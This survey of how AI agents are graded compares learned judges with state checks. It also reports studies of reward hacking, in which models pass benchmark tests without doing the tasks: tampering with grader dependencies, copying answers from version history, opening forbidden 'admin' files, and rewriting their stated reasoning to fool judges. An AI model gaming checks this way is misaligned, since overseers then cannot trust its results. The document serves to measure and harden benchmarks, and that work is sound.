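The first experiment used five recorded runs for each of 89 tasks. The verifier ranked the runs for each task and succeeded if the run it ranked first had passed the benchmark. It succeeded on 80 tasks. A judge that gives numerical scores succeeded on 74 with the same model, and on about 78 in its best published configuration. On 53 tasks, all five runs had the same outcome, so the ranking made no difference. On the other 36, the verifier succeeded on 30, while the judge succeeded on 24 with the same model and about 28 in its best configuration.

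The scoring rule may have helped the new verifier. When several runs tied for first place, the verifier got full credit if any of them had passed. A verifier that gave every run the same score would have earned full marks on all 36. The new verifier's verdicts have only five levels, so ties are more likely than with the judge's fine-grained scores.

In the second experiment, the agent received failed tests and counterexamples while it was still working:

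| Benchmark | Tasks | Agent alone | With the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, research-level mathematics | 12 | 8 | 11 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 87 | 63 | 73 |
| CyberGym, software security | 50 | 37 | 45 |

Across the three benchmarks, 30 tasks were solved only with the verifier and nine only without it, a split that is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the verifier made runs take about ten times as long. On the first two benchmarks, it also made the agent continue, up to three times, if it tried to stop without an accepted result. Some of the gain may come from that extra effort, since simple reminders did better than checks in Ning and colleagues' experiment. CyberGym is the fairest of the three comparisons because both versions had a limit of two hours per task and the verifier couldn't force the agent to continue.

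The evidence can also show that a benchmark's own tests are too weak. One Terminal-Bench task asks for a fast program that finds a matrix's largest eigenvalue and the matching eigenvector. The benchmark had passed a solution after testing its accuracy on only one random matrix of each size. The verifier tried 4,083 inputs and found a two-by-two matrix for which the solution returned a wrong eigenvector. Sun and colleagues call the solution reward hacking. It may be fairer to call it a bug in an extreme case, since the matrix mixes entries near 10²³ with entries below one, but the agent had seen a similar failure in its own tests and left the faulty code in place. Anyone who doubts the verdict can run the solution on that matrix.

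The verifier's mistakes can also be inspected. It misjudged six of the 36 contested tasks. In two, it couldn't run the decisive test. In two others, it read the instructions too literally, once rejecting a correct program for importing a standard Python module that the task didn't name. In the last two, it accepted a failed run after comparing the result with data the agent had produced. One of these tasks was to recover a damaged database, and the verifier used the agent's repaired copy as the reference. A stronger model corrected some of the other errors, but it also accepted that database.

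## Learned judges on live websites: the Universal Verifier

When an agent books a flight on an airline's real website, the reservation goes into a database that only the airline can read. A grader must therefore work out whether the booking went through from the agent's screenshots, actions and closing message. The best case for trusting a learned judge with this job is Microsoft's Universal Verifier, which Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*.

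### Two earlier judges

WebVoyager, a benchmark of tasks on public websites, includes a judge that receives a run's screenshots and the agent's final answer in a single prompt. On 300 tasks, its verdicts matched human verdicts 85.3% of the time (κ = 0.70), about as often as people agreed with each other. But the judge can accept a false final answer, and the decisive screenshot in a long run is easy to miss among dozens of others.

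WebJudge, which grades runs on the benchmark Online-Mind2Web, is meant to fix both problems. It lists the key points of the task, scores each screenshot's relevance from 1 to 5, and bases its verdict on the most relevant screenshots and the full list of actions. It never reads the agent's final answer. In a direct comparison, WebJudge agreed with people on 85.7% of runs, while WebVoyager's judge agreed with them on 78.7%.

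Judges did worse in 2025 tests on AgentRewardBench, the expert-reviewed collection mentioned in the WebArena section. None had a precision above 70%, so at least 30% of the runs each judge passed were failures. Wan and colleagues quote the equivalent figures for the benchmarks' own rule-based checks, which had a precision of 83.8% but recognised only 55.9% of the successes.

### How the Universal Verifier reaches a verdict

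One of the Universal Verifier's example tasks is to find the best men's face wash according to GQ or Men's Health and buy it on Amazon. A model first writes a rubric from the task alone, before the pipeline examines the agent's run. The rubric gives points for identifying the face wash, finding it on Amazon, and taking the purchase as far as the agent is allowed to without further permission. An early version wrote the rubric and scored the run against it in a single model call, and the criteria drifted towards whatever the agent had done.

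A model then scores every screenshot for relevance to each criterion. In the face-wash run, the early screenshots score highest on the magazine criterion and the last one on the purchase. For each criterion, the verifier examines only the few most relevant screenshots, choosing later ones when scores tie because they show the current state of the page. Wan and colleagues' experiments support this design. Adding more screenshots from the same run made a judge less accurate, even when the decisive one was always included, while adding meaningless images of the same size did not reduce accuracy.

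The verifier scores the rubric twice, first from the agent's actions and text, and then with the screenshots added. The screenshots override the agent's claims, which helps the verifier detect invented details. For example, one agent reported that an image-captioning model had improved a standard measure by 6.2%, but the page it had opened gave 2.8%.

There are two results. The process score is

r = points earned / points available

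counting only the criteria that apply. For example, a criterion about the price of a window seat drops out if the airline has no direct flight that day. The outcome is a yes or no to whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. The two can differ:

| What happened | Process | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A login wall stopped the agent, which reported it | full credit | failure |
| The agent got round a block and found the right answer elsewhere | success | success |
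| The agent chose the wrong date | loses points | failure |
| The agent did the task but also bought a warranty | loses points | failure |

The process score therefore separates the site's faults from the agent's, which a single verdict can't do. It also penalizes each mistake only once. In one task, the agent had to find which member of either of two boy bands had the longest surname, and then look up his net worth. It picked Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick and lost points for the name, but not for the net worth, because it had looked up Timberlake's correctly.

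A separate pass checks for side effects, because nobody can list in advance everything an agent might do wrong. In one run, the task was to compare shipping options for a coolant sensor, and the verifier detected that the agent had also added the sensor to the shopping cart.

Rosset and colleagues attribute about half of the improvement in agreement with people to the rubrics. Early rubrics included requirements that users hadn't asked for. In one task, a user wanted a concert in Nashville and some songs by the performers. Under the old rubric, the run lost points for missing ticket prices and links, and failed with five points out of nine. The same run scored five out of six under the new rubric and passed.

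### How often it agrees with people

Rosset and colleagues tested the verifier on two sets of runs by Fara-7B, a small Microsoft agent. Their own annotators labelled 140 runs on WebTailBench, another benchmark of web tasks. Outside annotators from the company Browserbase labelled 106 runs on Online-Mind2Web, with at least two people for nearly every run. These are the results for outcomes:

| Judge | Model | FPR, 140 runs | FNR | κ | FPR, 106 runs | FNR | κ |
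|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's | GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| WebVoyager's | GPT-5.2 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 0.07 | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.58 |

A newer model made the older judges stricter, so they passed fewer failed runs but also rejected more successful ones. Rosset and colleagues' own tests suggest that the Universal Verifier's advantage depends on both its design and the model, although they attribute it to the design alone. When GPT-4o ran the whole Universal Verifier on the 140 runs, κ was 0.53, well above the 0.31 of WebVoyager's judge with the same model, but the false-positive rate was 0.36.

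The first set makes the verifier look somewhat better than it is, because its designer spent three weeks and 32 experiments improving its agreement with those same labels. The second set is a fairer test in that respect but has another problem.

The Browserbase annotators judged each run twice, once before and once after seeing the Universal Verifier's verdict and reasons. The figures in the table use the second set of labels. Against the first set, the verifier's κ falls from 0.58 to 0.39, and it misses 62% of the runs that people considered successes. The annotators' agreement with each other was 0.57 before they saw the verdicts and 0.53 after. So the paper's claim that the verifier agrees with people as often as they agree with each other holds only for the labels that the verifier had influenced.

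The annotators changed about one in six of their outcome judgements after seeing the reasons. Of the 34 changes, 31 were from success to failure. The published rates imply that the annotators counted about 30 of the 106 runs as successes at first and about 17 afterwards, while the verifier passed about 15.

Some of these changes were clearly corrections. In one run, the agent was looking for the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. An annotator trusted the result because the agent had set the right filters, then learned from the verifier's explanation that the same list included a cheaper car. But annotators may also have deferred to confident explanations, and the experiment can't separate deference from correction. The verifier's real agreement with careful people is probably between 0.39 and 0.58. The comparison on this set is also slightly unfair to WebJudge,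 since the annotators never saw its reasons.

Error rates measured on one weak agent may not hold for a stronger one. On WebVoyager's tasks, the Universal Verifier passed 71.0% of GPT-5's runs, while WebVoyager's own judge passed 90.6%. On the 140 runs, the Universal Verifier missed 32% of successes and passed 1% of failures. With those error rates, it could pass at most 68% of runs even if the agent always succeeded, so at least one of the rates must be different for GPT-5.

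### Filtering runs for training

Developers often train an agent to imitate successful runs, and on live sites a judge has to identify those runs. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 attempts and 300 succeed. At the error rates from the 140 runs, WebJudge would keep 201 successes (300 × 0.67) and 154 failures (700 × 0.22). The Universal Verifier would keep 204 successes (300 × 0.68) and 7 failures (700 × 0.01).

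| Judge | Source of the error rates | Runs kept | Share that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebJudge | 140 runs | 355 | 57% |
| Universal Verifier | 140 runs | 211 | 97% |
| WebJudge | 106 runs | 544 | 49% |
| Universal Verifier | 106 runs | 263 | 79% |
| Universal Verifier | 106 runs, first labels | 149 | 77% |

The judges in the first two rows both reject about a third of the successful runs, so they differ almost entirely in the failures they accept. Rejecting a successful run does little harm because more attempts can replace it, unless the judge keeps rejecting the same kind of task. Accepting a failed run trains the agent to stop early or to claim things it hasn't done.

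The 97% depends heavily on the false-positive rate of 0.01. The published rates imply that only 59 of the 140 runs were failures, and a judge whose true false-positive rate was 5% would have about a one in 20 chance of passing none of them. At 5%, the share of sound runs would be 85%, still much better than WebJudge's 57%.

### Judges in late 2026

Judges have since passed the 70% ceiling on precision. WebJudge reached 82.0% on AgentRewardBench, though it recognised only 47.8% of the successful runs. In November, *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tested newer judges on 292 of the same runs, using text but no screenshots. Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 (with and without reasoning) had 77–89% precision and 35–65% recall. Current judges are therefore more cautious than their predecessors and still reject many successful runs.

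Precision is a poor measure of a judge without the matching recall. Subramanian also tested decision models, which answer a question with a probability instead of written text, so how cautious they are depends partly on the threshold for passing a run. A small decision model, Kev-4B, recognised 88.0% of the successes with 65.3% precision when it passed every run it rated above 50%. With a threshold high enough to match the 81.8% precision of GPT-5.6 with reasoning, it recognised only 29.3%.

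Judges can also misjudge many runs and still produce a nearly correct benchmark score. In *StructAgent* (2026), a judge modelled on WebJudge disagreed with people on 21 of 150 runs. It passed seven failed runs and rejected 14 successful ones. These errors partly cancel, so the success rate was off by only 4.7 points. That may be accurate enough for a leaderboard, but training uses the individual verdicts.

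Giving the judge more than screenshots can improve its accuracy. *WebRetriever* (2026) describes a grader that also reads the requests the browser sends to the website, which show whether the agent applied a filter or ran a search. On Online-Mind2Web runs, its verdicts matched human judgments 97.0% of the time, compared with 87.0% for WebJudge with o4-mini. The new grader used Claude Sonnet 4.5, so some of the gain may come from the model. Reading these requests is the closest a grader on a live site can get to reading the site's state, but as with WebArena Verified, they show what the agent asked for, not what the site stored.

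Agreement also depends on how hard the runs are to judge. In *iPrefBench* (2026), a judge with rubrics agreed with people on 97% of 100 phone-agent runs (κ = 0.94). Wan and colleagues deliberately collected runs whose outcome is unclear from the screenshots. On these, even a human expert had a precision of only 80.3% and a recall of 84.1%, while the coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, had a precision of 87.2% and a recall of 70.3%. Judges do worse when they are compared with a state check, as OpenComputer's 120 runs showed.

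### Scores that don't tie: LLM-as-a-Verifier

A judge that gives whole-number scores can rate a sound run and a flawed one equally, even if it is less sure of the second. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, recover this lost information. Before a language model writes a score, it assigns a probability to each possible score, and their method takes the average:

score = Σ p(v) × v

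where v is each possible score and p(v) is its probability. If the model gives one run a 5 with probability 0.9 and a 4 with probability 0.1, the score is 4.9. If the probabilities for another run are 0.6 and 0.4, the score is 4.6. An ordinary judge would normally give both runs a 5. The full method uses 20 levels and averages over several criteria and repeated calls.

In one case, two agents had to speed up a slow database query without changing its output. The first waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared the results. The second compared results on an altered copy of the database, and its query failed the benchmark's test. Over 100 repetitions, an ordinary five-point judge scored the correct run higher 12 times and tied the two runs 88 times. The 20-level average was higher for the correct run 77 times and for the failed one 23 times, with no ties.

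On a larger set of pairs from Terminal-Bench, accuracy rose from 74.7% with one evaluation to 77.5% with 16. Averaging removes random errors but not mistakes that the model makes every time.

Another experiment in the paper suggests that much of the benefit comes from avoiding ties. GPT-5.5's whole-number scores ranked the correct run first in 74.9% of pairs and tied the two runs in 10.9%. When a second model read GPT-5.5's reasoning and produced averaged scores, the correct run ranked first in 80.1% of pairs, with no ties. But breaking GPT-5.5's ties at random would have given it an accuracy of about 80.4%.

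The method is mainly used to choose the best of several attempts. GPT-5.5 solved 83.1% of Terminal-Bench tasks in one attempt and 86.5% when the verifier chose from five attempts. Always choosing the best one would have reached 92.1%. A benchmark or training filter requires certifying that an attempt succeeded, which is harder than choosing the best one. Kwok and colleagues tested the method on command-line work, code, robot videos and medical records, but not on live websites.

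### Repeatability and cost

Unlike a state check, a judge may grade the same run differently each time. Running the Universal Verifier repeatedly with identical prompts gave κ values from 0.64 to 0.71, mostly because it writes a new rubric each time. That spread is large enough to make a useless prompt change look like an improvement. The verifier can repeat its final scoring steps and take a majority vote, but this doesn't correct a bad rubric.

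Learned judges give steadier verdicts when they answer a narrow question than when they compare two chat answers. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 decide whether agents with unfinished work had admitted it, not mentioned it or claimed to have finished. The verdict was the same in all eight repetitions for 91.1% of the 774 runs. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) repeated a GPT-4.1 evaluation that compared chat answers to 500 prompts, and found that 21.2% of the individual outcomes changed, although the total moved by only about one point.

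Judges also cost more per verdict than a short program. The Universal Verifier made 65 model calls for one run with 47 screenshots: three to write the rubric and score it from the actions, 47 to rate the screenshots, ten to extract evidence and five for the remaining steps. Rosset and colleagues give no price, but as a rough guide, Subramanian paid about half a cent for each chat answer that GPT-5.6 graded with reasoning, and about 0.8 cents with Claude Opus 5.5. At half a cent per call, the 65 calls would cost about 33 cents, and judging 100,000 training attempts would cost about $33,000. The true figure could be quite different, because screenshots and chat answers differ in length and a cheaper model can rate the screenshots.

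Small specialised judges greatly reduce this cost. Wan and colleagues report that SeekJudge, with 9 billion parameters, costs hundreds of times less than a large commercial model. It also processes early screenshots while the agent is still working, which cut the delay judging added to each training round from 18.3 seconds to 7.9.

### What a judge can grade that a state check can't

A judge can grade a new task as soon as someone writes the instruction. The Universal Verifier regraded about 1,500 tasks from three benchmarks without task-specific code. The verifier itself required roughly 3,000 lines of code and 2,000 lines of prompts, but its developers could reuse all of it on the next website.

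Judges can also assess work that has no single correct result, such as a report or a piece of analysis. *APEX-Agents* (2026) grades professional tasks against about four criteria each. Gemini 3 Flash judges each criterion from the agent's output and a log of its changes, and it matched experts on 98.5% of criteria. If its errors were independent, it would judge every criterion correctly on about 94% of tasks. Its job was much narrower than deciding whether a report is good, because the experts had already decided what good work should contain.

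An agent's conduct during a run is harder to check than its outcome. *Catching One in Five* (2026) points out that matching the final database state can't show where an agent's behaviour went wrong. A judge that looks only at outcomes has a similar limitation. In *trajectory-judge* (2026), such a judge detected 34% of the runs in which an agent had used the wrong tool, while judges that examined every step detected all of them. In *OSWorld-Pro*, the judge decides at each step which subgoal the agent is pursuing, whether the subgoal is still feasible, and whether the step makes progress.

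Learned judges still detect unrequested side effects poorly. In Subramanian's tests, the four general-purpose judges had F1 scores of 84–90% for noticing that an agent was repeating itself, but only 27–34% for side effects. The side-effect scores are rough because the sample contained only 19 cases. Many side effects also never appear on a screen the agent visited. A strict state diff would find them at once, but none is available on a live site.

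A judge also needs a complete record to assess an agent's conduct, but agents increasingly hand work to other agents or summarise their own history. Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026), in *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, hid some of the steps in tool-use runs that a judge had assessed correctly. When another agent appeared to have done part of the work, 30.9% of the correct verdicts became wrong or unusable. When a marker replaced the early history, 20.3% did. Restoring the missing steps repaired 85.5% of the failures across all their tests.

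## Passing the check without doing the task: an audit of terminal benchmarks

An agent's claims don't affect a state check, but the agent may be able to leave a state that passes without doing the task. Researchers call this reward hacking and have studied it most closely in terminal benchmarks, where an agent uses a command line on a small Linux machine to do a task such as repairing a database or configuring a server. When the agent stops, test scripts inspect the state it left on the machine.

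The agent that did nothing passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks without trying to cheat. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents succeed when they do try. They took 1,968 tasks from five terminal benchmarks and told Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 to pass the tests without solving the tasks. The models saw the instructions but not the tests. A learned judge classed three quarters of the 4,848 passing runs as hacks and the rest as honest solutions. The researchers reviewed 49 of the affected tasks by hand and found no mistakes. The models passed 323 tasks, or 16%, by cheating.

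The true number is probably higher. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), published in October by an overlapping team, reports the same number of hacking runs but attributes them to 409 of 1,860 tasks, or 22%. The counts differ only for the Terminal-Bench family, so the teams may have counted tasks that appear in several versions differently. Better attackers also find more weaknesses. On 102 Terminal-Bench tasks chosen because a model could solve them honestly, Claude Opus 5 hacked 87% within three attempts.

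### What the attackers exploited

Some tests are incomplete. One task asked for an independent copy of a disk image, but the test only confirmed that a file with the right contents existed. Another test looked for a required line in a configuration file without checking that the line had any effect.

In other tasks, the agent can read the answer. A benchmark built from real software repairs may leave the original repair in the project's version history. According to *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026), an agent could pass all 812 tasks in WebArena, a web benchmark, without doing them, partly because it could access the reference answers.

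The worst benchmark design lets the agent alter the grader. Test scripts depend on other software on the machine, and an agent that controls the machine can change that software to make any work pass. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) cites an attack of this kind that scored 100% on Terminal-Bench and two coding benchmarks without solving any task.

Fixing one weakness in a check may leave others. One task asked for a virtual display with three screen resolutions, and agents found three unrelated ways to make the machine appear to have such a display.

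### Attack, repair, confirm

Zhong and colleagues therefore repair each check repeatedly, using three agents:

1. An attacker tries to pass the task without solving it, with up to three attempts per round.
2. A fixer studies the successful attack and edits the check to reject it.
3. A solver attempts the task honestly. If it passes, the edit stays. If it fails, the system discards the edit and shows the fixer what went wrong.

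The loop stops when the attacker has no new attacks to try or after ten rounds. The solver is necessary because the easiest way to stop every attack is to reject everything. The attacker can read the check for most of the process, which helps it find weaknesses that a stronger model might find without reading it. A repair to shared grading code applies to every task that uses that code.

The attacker and fixer were both Gemini 3 Flash. Stronger models, which couldn't read the checks, then attacked the results:

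| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| KernelBench, attacks by Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0% |
| KernelBench, attacks by Claude Opus 4.7 | 61% | 0% |
| KernelBench, Gemini given a published method | 62% | 0% |
| Terminal-Bench, attacks by Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39% | 17% |
| Terminal-Bench, Gemini given a published method | 50% | 39% |
| Terminal-Bench, honest attempts by Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 65% |

The tasks in KernelBench are to write fast programs for graphics processors. They all use the same check, so the researchers measured the attacks on only one task, a matrix multiplication.

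Stopping every attack on KernelBench without rejecting honest attempts took an extra step. To save effort, the loop tested each edit on a fixed reference solution instead of running a solver model. That solution didn't use the standard way of loading a custom program, so nobody noticed when the fixer blocked that method. The loop's final check stopped every attack but also rejected every honest attempt. The researchers then showed the fixer an honest solution that the check had rejected, and the fixer relaxed two of the defences. Honest attempts then passed 98% of the time for Gemini and 92% for Claude, the same as at the start or slightly better, and the attacks still failed.

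### Why Terminal-Bench stayed above zero

Repairs to the check for one KernelBench task are easy to reuse in others. The final check for the matrix task includes repairs that the loop made while working on 13 other tasks. Terminal-Bench's 77 tasks have different tests, so many repairs help only one task.

The loop also fixes only the flaws its attacker finds. People devised the eight published methods for passing Terminal-Bench's checks without doing the task, and these methods tamper with software the grader depends on. Gemini 3 Flash didn't find enough of these methods in ten rounds for the loop to block them.

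A few tasks can't be graded from the final state. One asks the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, so that nobody can recover the data. From inside the test machine, the result looks the same as an ordinary deletion, so the grader would need other evidence, such as access to the underlying disk.

The repairs made some checks too strict. In a task about debugging a statistical model, the fixer added a comparison with reference calculations, which caught agents that faked success but also rejected honest solutions that had changed the formula the model was minimising. Overall, the gap between the pass rates of honest attempts and attacks still widened, from 37 to 48.5 percentage points.

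### Grade outside the agent's reach

CUA-Gym uses different agents to build a task and write its reward. Zeng and colleagues instead separate the grader from the agent doing the task. They first run the reference solution on a throwaway machine and list the files it changes. After the agent's run, they copy only the listed files to a fresh machine, where the grader uses its own software. An improved version of the repair loop then looks for remaining weaknesses in the tests or the file list.

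A small model, GPT-5.6 Luna, did the repairs on Terminal-Bench. These are the success rates for single attempts by Claude Opus 5 on the 102 tasks:

| Type of attempt | Original | Grader moved | Repair loop only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% | 91.2% |
| Attack without a hint | 69.9% | 30.1% | 33.3% | 12.1% |
| Attack with a published method | 95.4% | 18.3% | 82.0% | 5.2% |
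| Attack by an agent that can read the check | 99.3% | 96.1% | 92.8% | 63.1% |

Moving the grader stopped most of the published attacks, while the repair loop alone stopped few. But moving the grader isn't enough if the wrong files are copied along with it. In one coding task, the system copied the whole project folder, including tests that the agent could rewrite. The repair loop limited the copy to the one file the agent was supposed to change, then needed several more rounds to block other ways to pass without doing the task.

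This version barely reduced the honest success rate because every edit had to get through a review, work with known honest solutions and allow a new solver to pass. Without these safeguards, the rate fell to 71.2%.

The least reassuring result is in the last row, where an agent that could read the repaired checks still succeeded in 63.1% of attacks, because many benchmarks do publish their checks. On KernelBench, the three test models succeeded in 0–2% of attacks when they couldn't read the check's code and 44–81% when they could. An agent in training usually can't read the code, but it receives a reward after every attempt and can learn from it. The attackers in the June tests got no such feedback, so their results may understate what a trained agent could find.

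### Keep answers out of the environment

In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) at the data company Scale AI used AI judges to examine 3,810 passing runs from five benchmarks. They reviewed only passes, unlike the WebArena audits, which reviewed only failures. A pass is unearned if the agent didn't actually solve the task. It counts as a violation only if there is evidence that the agent knowingly used a specific illegitimate method that affected its grade or was meant to.

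The two kinds of unearned pass need different responses. In one run, an agent wrote the seven tests it was asked for but put them in a new file instead of the required one. The grader should have caught the error, but nothing suggests that the agent was trying to cheat.

The rates varied most on SWE-Bench Pro, which asks agents to change real software projects:

| Model | Passed tasks compared | Violations | Other unearned passes |
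|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 104 | 2% | 28% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% | 2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% | 4% |

On Terminal-Bench 2.1, violation rates ranged from 0% to 13%. Most violations by Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol across the five benchmarks involved finding the reference solution in a project's version history.

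Such passes can reverse a ranking. In the full SWE-Bench Pro sample, Fable 5 passed 52 of 70 tasks and Fable 5.1 passed 36, with one attempt each. With violations removed, Fable 5 has 13 passes and Fable 5.1 has 32. Fable 5 might have solved some of the 39 tasks it lost honestly if it hadn't found the answers, but we can't tell from its score.

The fall in violations between generations doesn't prove that the newer models are more honest, because Luo and colleagues used existing runs, which may have differed in access to version history and the internet. The labels are also uncertain. Two of the researchers independently labelled 39 runs and agreed on 31. The judges matched their labels on all 31, but those were presumably the clearer cases.

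To keep agents from finding an answer, a repair must close every route to it. In one task, a repair removed the solution from the version history, and replaying the original hack failed. But when agents tried the task afresh, one of seven found a copy of the hidden tests elsewhere on the machine. In another task, three models had downloaded the robot description they were supposed to reconstruct, each from a different address, so the researchers blocked all internet access. Fable 5 then solved the task legitimately in one of three attempts, and the other models failed. Repairs therefore need to be tested with new attempts as well as a replay, to find other routes and to confirm that the task can still be solved.

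### Test the check with wrong solutions

CUA-Gym requires a check to accept the reference solution and reject the untouched starting state, but a check that does both can still accept near misses. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains 4,993 test cases for 222 tasks, divided into reference solutions, other valid solutions, ordinary mistakes and deliberate attacks.

They also used mutation testing, which tests the test cases. They changed one condition in a check and ran all the cases again. If no verdict changed, none of the cases exercised that condition, and a fault in it could go unnoticed.

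Before settling on the 222 tasks, Yin and colleagues screened the official checks and discarded all 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench. In 35 of them, the program that read the test results counted skipped tests as passes. Running a single wrong solution that caused a test to be skipped would have revealed this.

Checks written by language models tend to have the opposite fault, rejecting valid solutions. The best of 19 models in the main comparison, GPT-6 Astra, wrote checks that rejected 94.6% of invalid solutions but accepted only 67.4% of valid ones. In the records that Yin and colleagues analysed, about nine in ten wrongful rejections came from checks that rejected every case for their task. One check for a banking task omitted a legitimate lookup from its list of permitted tools, so it rejected all nine correct runs. The model that wrote it had never confirmed that a complete correct solution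 could pass. Zhang and colleagues also report in *Veritas* that official checks more often accept wrong work, while generated checks more often reject correct work.

### Planted shortcuts

These audits show which tasks agents can cheat on, but judges have to decide which runs were hacks. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) avoids relying on judges by planting a shortcut in the environment and monitoring its use. For each shortcut, the paper defines a function h(o, a), which is 1 if action a, taken after observation o, uses the shortcut and 0 otherwise. A program can then count the runs in which h is ever 1.

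The study tested 12 models on 21 text games that contained shortcuts, such as a hidden file with the solution. Averaged over four kinds of shortcut, cheating rates ranged from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. In a separate experiment, five models mostly cheated more as the games became harder.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) applies the method to 89 command-line tasks. The researchers put the solution and the tests in a folder called "admin", recorded every access to them, and varied the warning:

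| Instruction | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 34.5% | 30.7% | 22.7% | 44.9% | 47.7% |
| Avoid unintended solutions | 15.9% | 17.4% | 11.8% | 25.0% | 59.8% |
| Don't exploit an information leak | 5.7% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 5.7% | 52.3% |
| Don't access solutions or tests | 0.0% | 1.1% | 0.0% | 3.4% | 7.0% |
| Don't read the admin folder | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.5% | 16.3% |

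The first row is hard to interpret as cheating. A note in the folder explained what the files were for, but the published text doesn't forbid reading them. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, said so in its final report and offered to redo the work without them. The lower rows are better evidence of rule-breaking. In one run, GLM-5.2 executed the forbidden files and afterwards reasoned that the rule prohibited only reading them.

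The monitor can't detect any other kind of cheating, so the overall rates of hacking are at least this high. The second row is the most realistic because a designer can't forbid a specific weakness that nobody has found yet.

Warnings worked much less well in *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026). Seven agents had to build models that predict values from tables of data. Shortcuts raised the score on a public test but not on a hidden one, and learned judges compared the two scores when labelling each run. They classed 60.2% of runs as reward hacking when agents got no warning, and 54.0% when a warning described the forbidden kinds of shortcut.

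Some of the unwarned cases are debatable. In one task, each row identifies the person or device it came from, and the shortcut is to average that source's earlier results. An agent told only to maximise the public score might reasonably do this. The 54.0% with the warning is harder to excuse. The warning may have had little effect because these shortcuts are ways of modelling the data, which are harder to recognise and avoid than a forbidden folder.

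A model's cheating rate on one test doesn't predict its rate on another. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni ran four of their models on two other hacking benchmarks. The models cheated in 78–100% of tasks on the benchmark they could pass only by cheating, and in at most 2% on the other.

### Are judges easier to fool?

A judge that reads the agent's text can be fooled by text alone. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) rewrote the agent's stated reasoning in 800 web runs and left its actions and screenshots unchanged. This raised the false-positive rates of leading judges by up to 90%. Better prompts and more computation reduced the effect but didn't remove it. The same edits would have no effect on a check that reads only the database.

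Judges are also poor at telling real successes from failures that look like successes. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) measures this by AUROC, the chance that a judge ranks a random real success above a random false one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The paper tested five judge models with several prompts on τ²-bench, and no pairing of model and prompt exceeded 0.65, even when the judge received the full task specification. The models included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and o3-mini, so newer judges may do better.

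These judges relied on the record of the run. Ning and colleagues' judges could query the service itself, and they averaged 97% accuracy across correct and failed states on 48 tasks with altered starting data. The programs in the same study averaged 93% with one model and 90% with the other. A judge that can read the state may therefore be at least as accurate as an untested program on ordinary mistakes, but nobody in that experiment was trying to fool either grader.

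Where a state check is located and how well it is tested matter more for preventing deliberate cheating than how precise it is. Claude Opus 5 defeated the original Terminal-Bench checks in 70% of attacks, but in only 12% after the grader was moved and the tests were repaired. Repairs to a state check also last, while a judge may accept the same false claim when it is reworded. The agent that learned to exploit Gaia2's grader did so through the grader's model-based part.

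None of these studies tested the same attackers against both a state check and a judge on the same tasks, so the two can only be compared indirectly. The large audits also come from command-line work, where an agent has unusual control over its machine. An agent clicking through a web shop normally can't alter the grader, so its attacks would depend more on incomplete tests and exposed answers. The Terminal-Bench rates don't show how often those attacks would succeed.

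## The cost of building, copying and resetting environments

A state check needs every run to start from a known state, and the best-defended terminal benchmarks also need a fresh machine for the grader. Training can require thousands of environment copies a day, and their cost depends mainly on how much of the environment each copy includes.

### What a snapshot has to include

In June 2026, DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, released StateFork, a common set of commands for building an environment, running programs in it, saving it and restoring it. Developers can choose among seven backends, the systems that do the copying, without changing the agent.

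DAPLab's example is an agent debugging a web application. It has installed packages, started two servers, logged in to a test service and reproduced the bug in a browser. Trying several repairs from that point requires restoring the database, the files, the memory of the running programs, their caches, and the terminal's current folder and settings.

An incomplete copy or reset can be worse than a slow one because it can affect the result of another run. Suppose the calendar application from the first section keeps the week's events in memory to load pages faster. After a run, the test system restores the database but leaves the application running. Event 41 is back on Thursday in the database, but the page still shows it on Friday. The next agent sees that the meeting has already moved, changes nothing and fails the check. *Agentic Data Environments* (Ang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also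 describes the opposite mistake, in which the test system copies a running program but not the database it is connected to. Both copies of the program then write to the same tables.

The methods differ in what they save:

| Method | Saves | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Database copy | tables | other files, running programs, caches |
| Container layer (Docker, Podman) | files, including installed packages | running programs, open connections, terminal settings |
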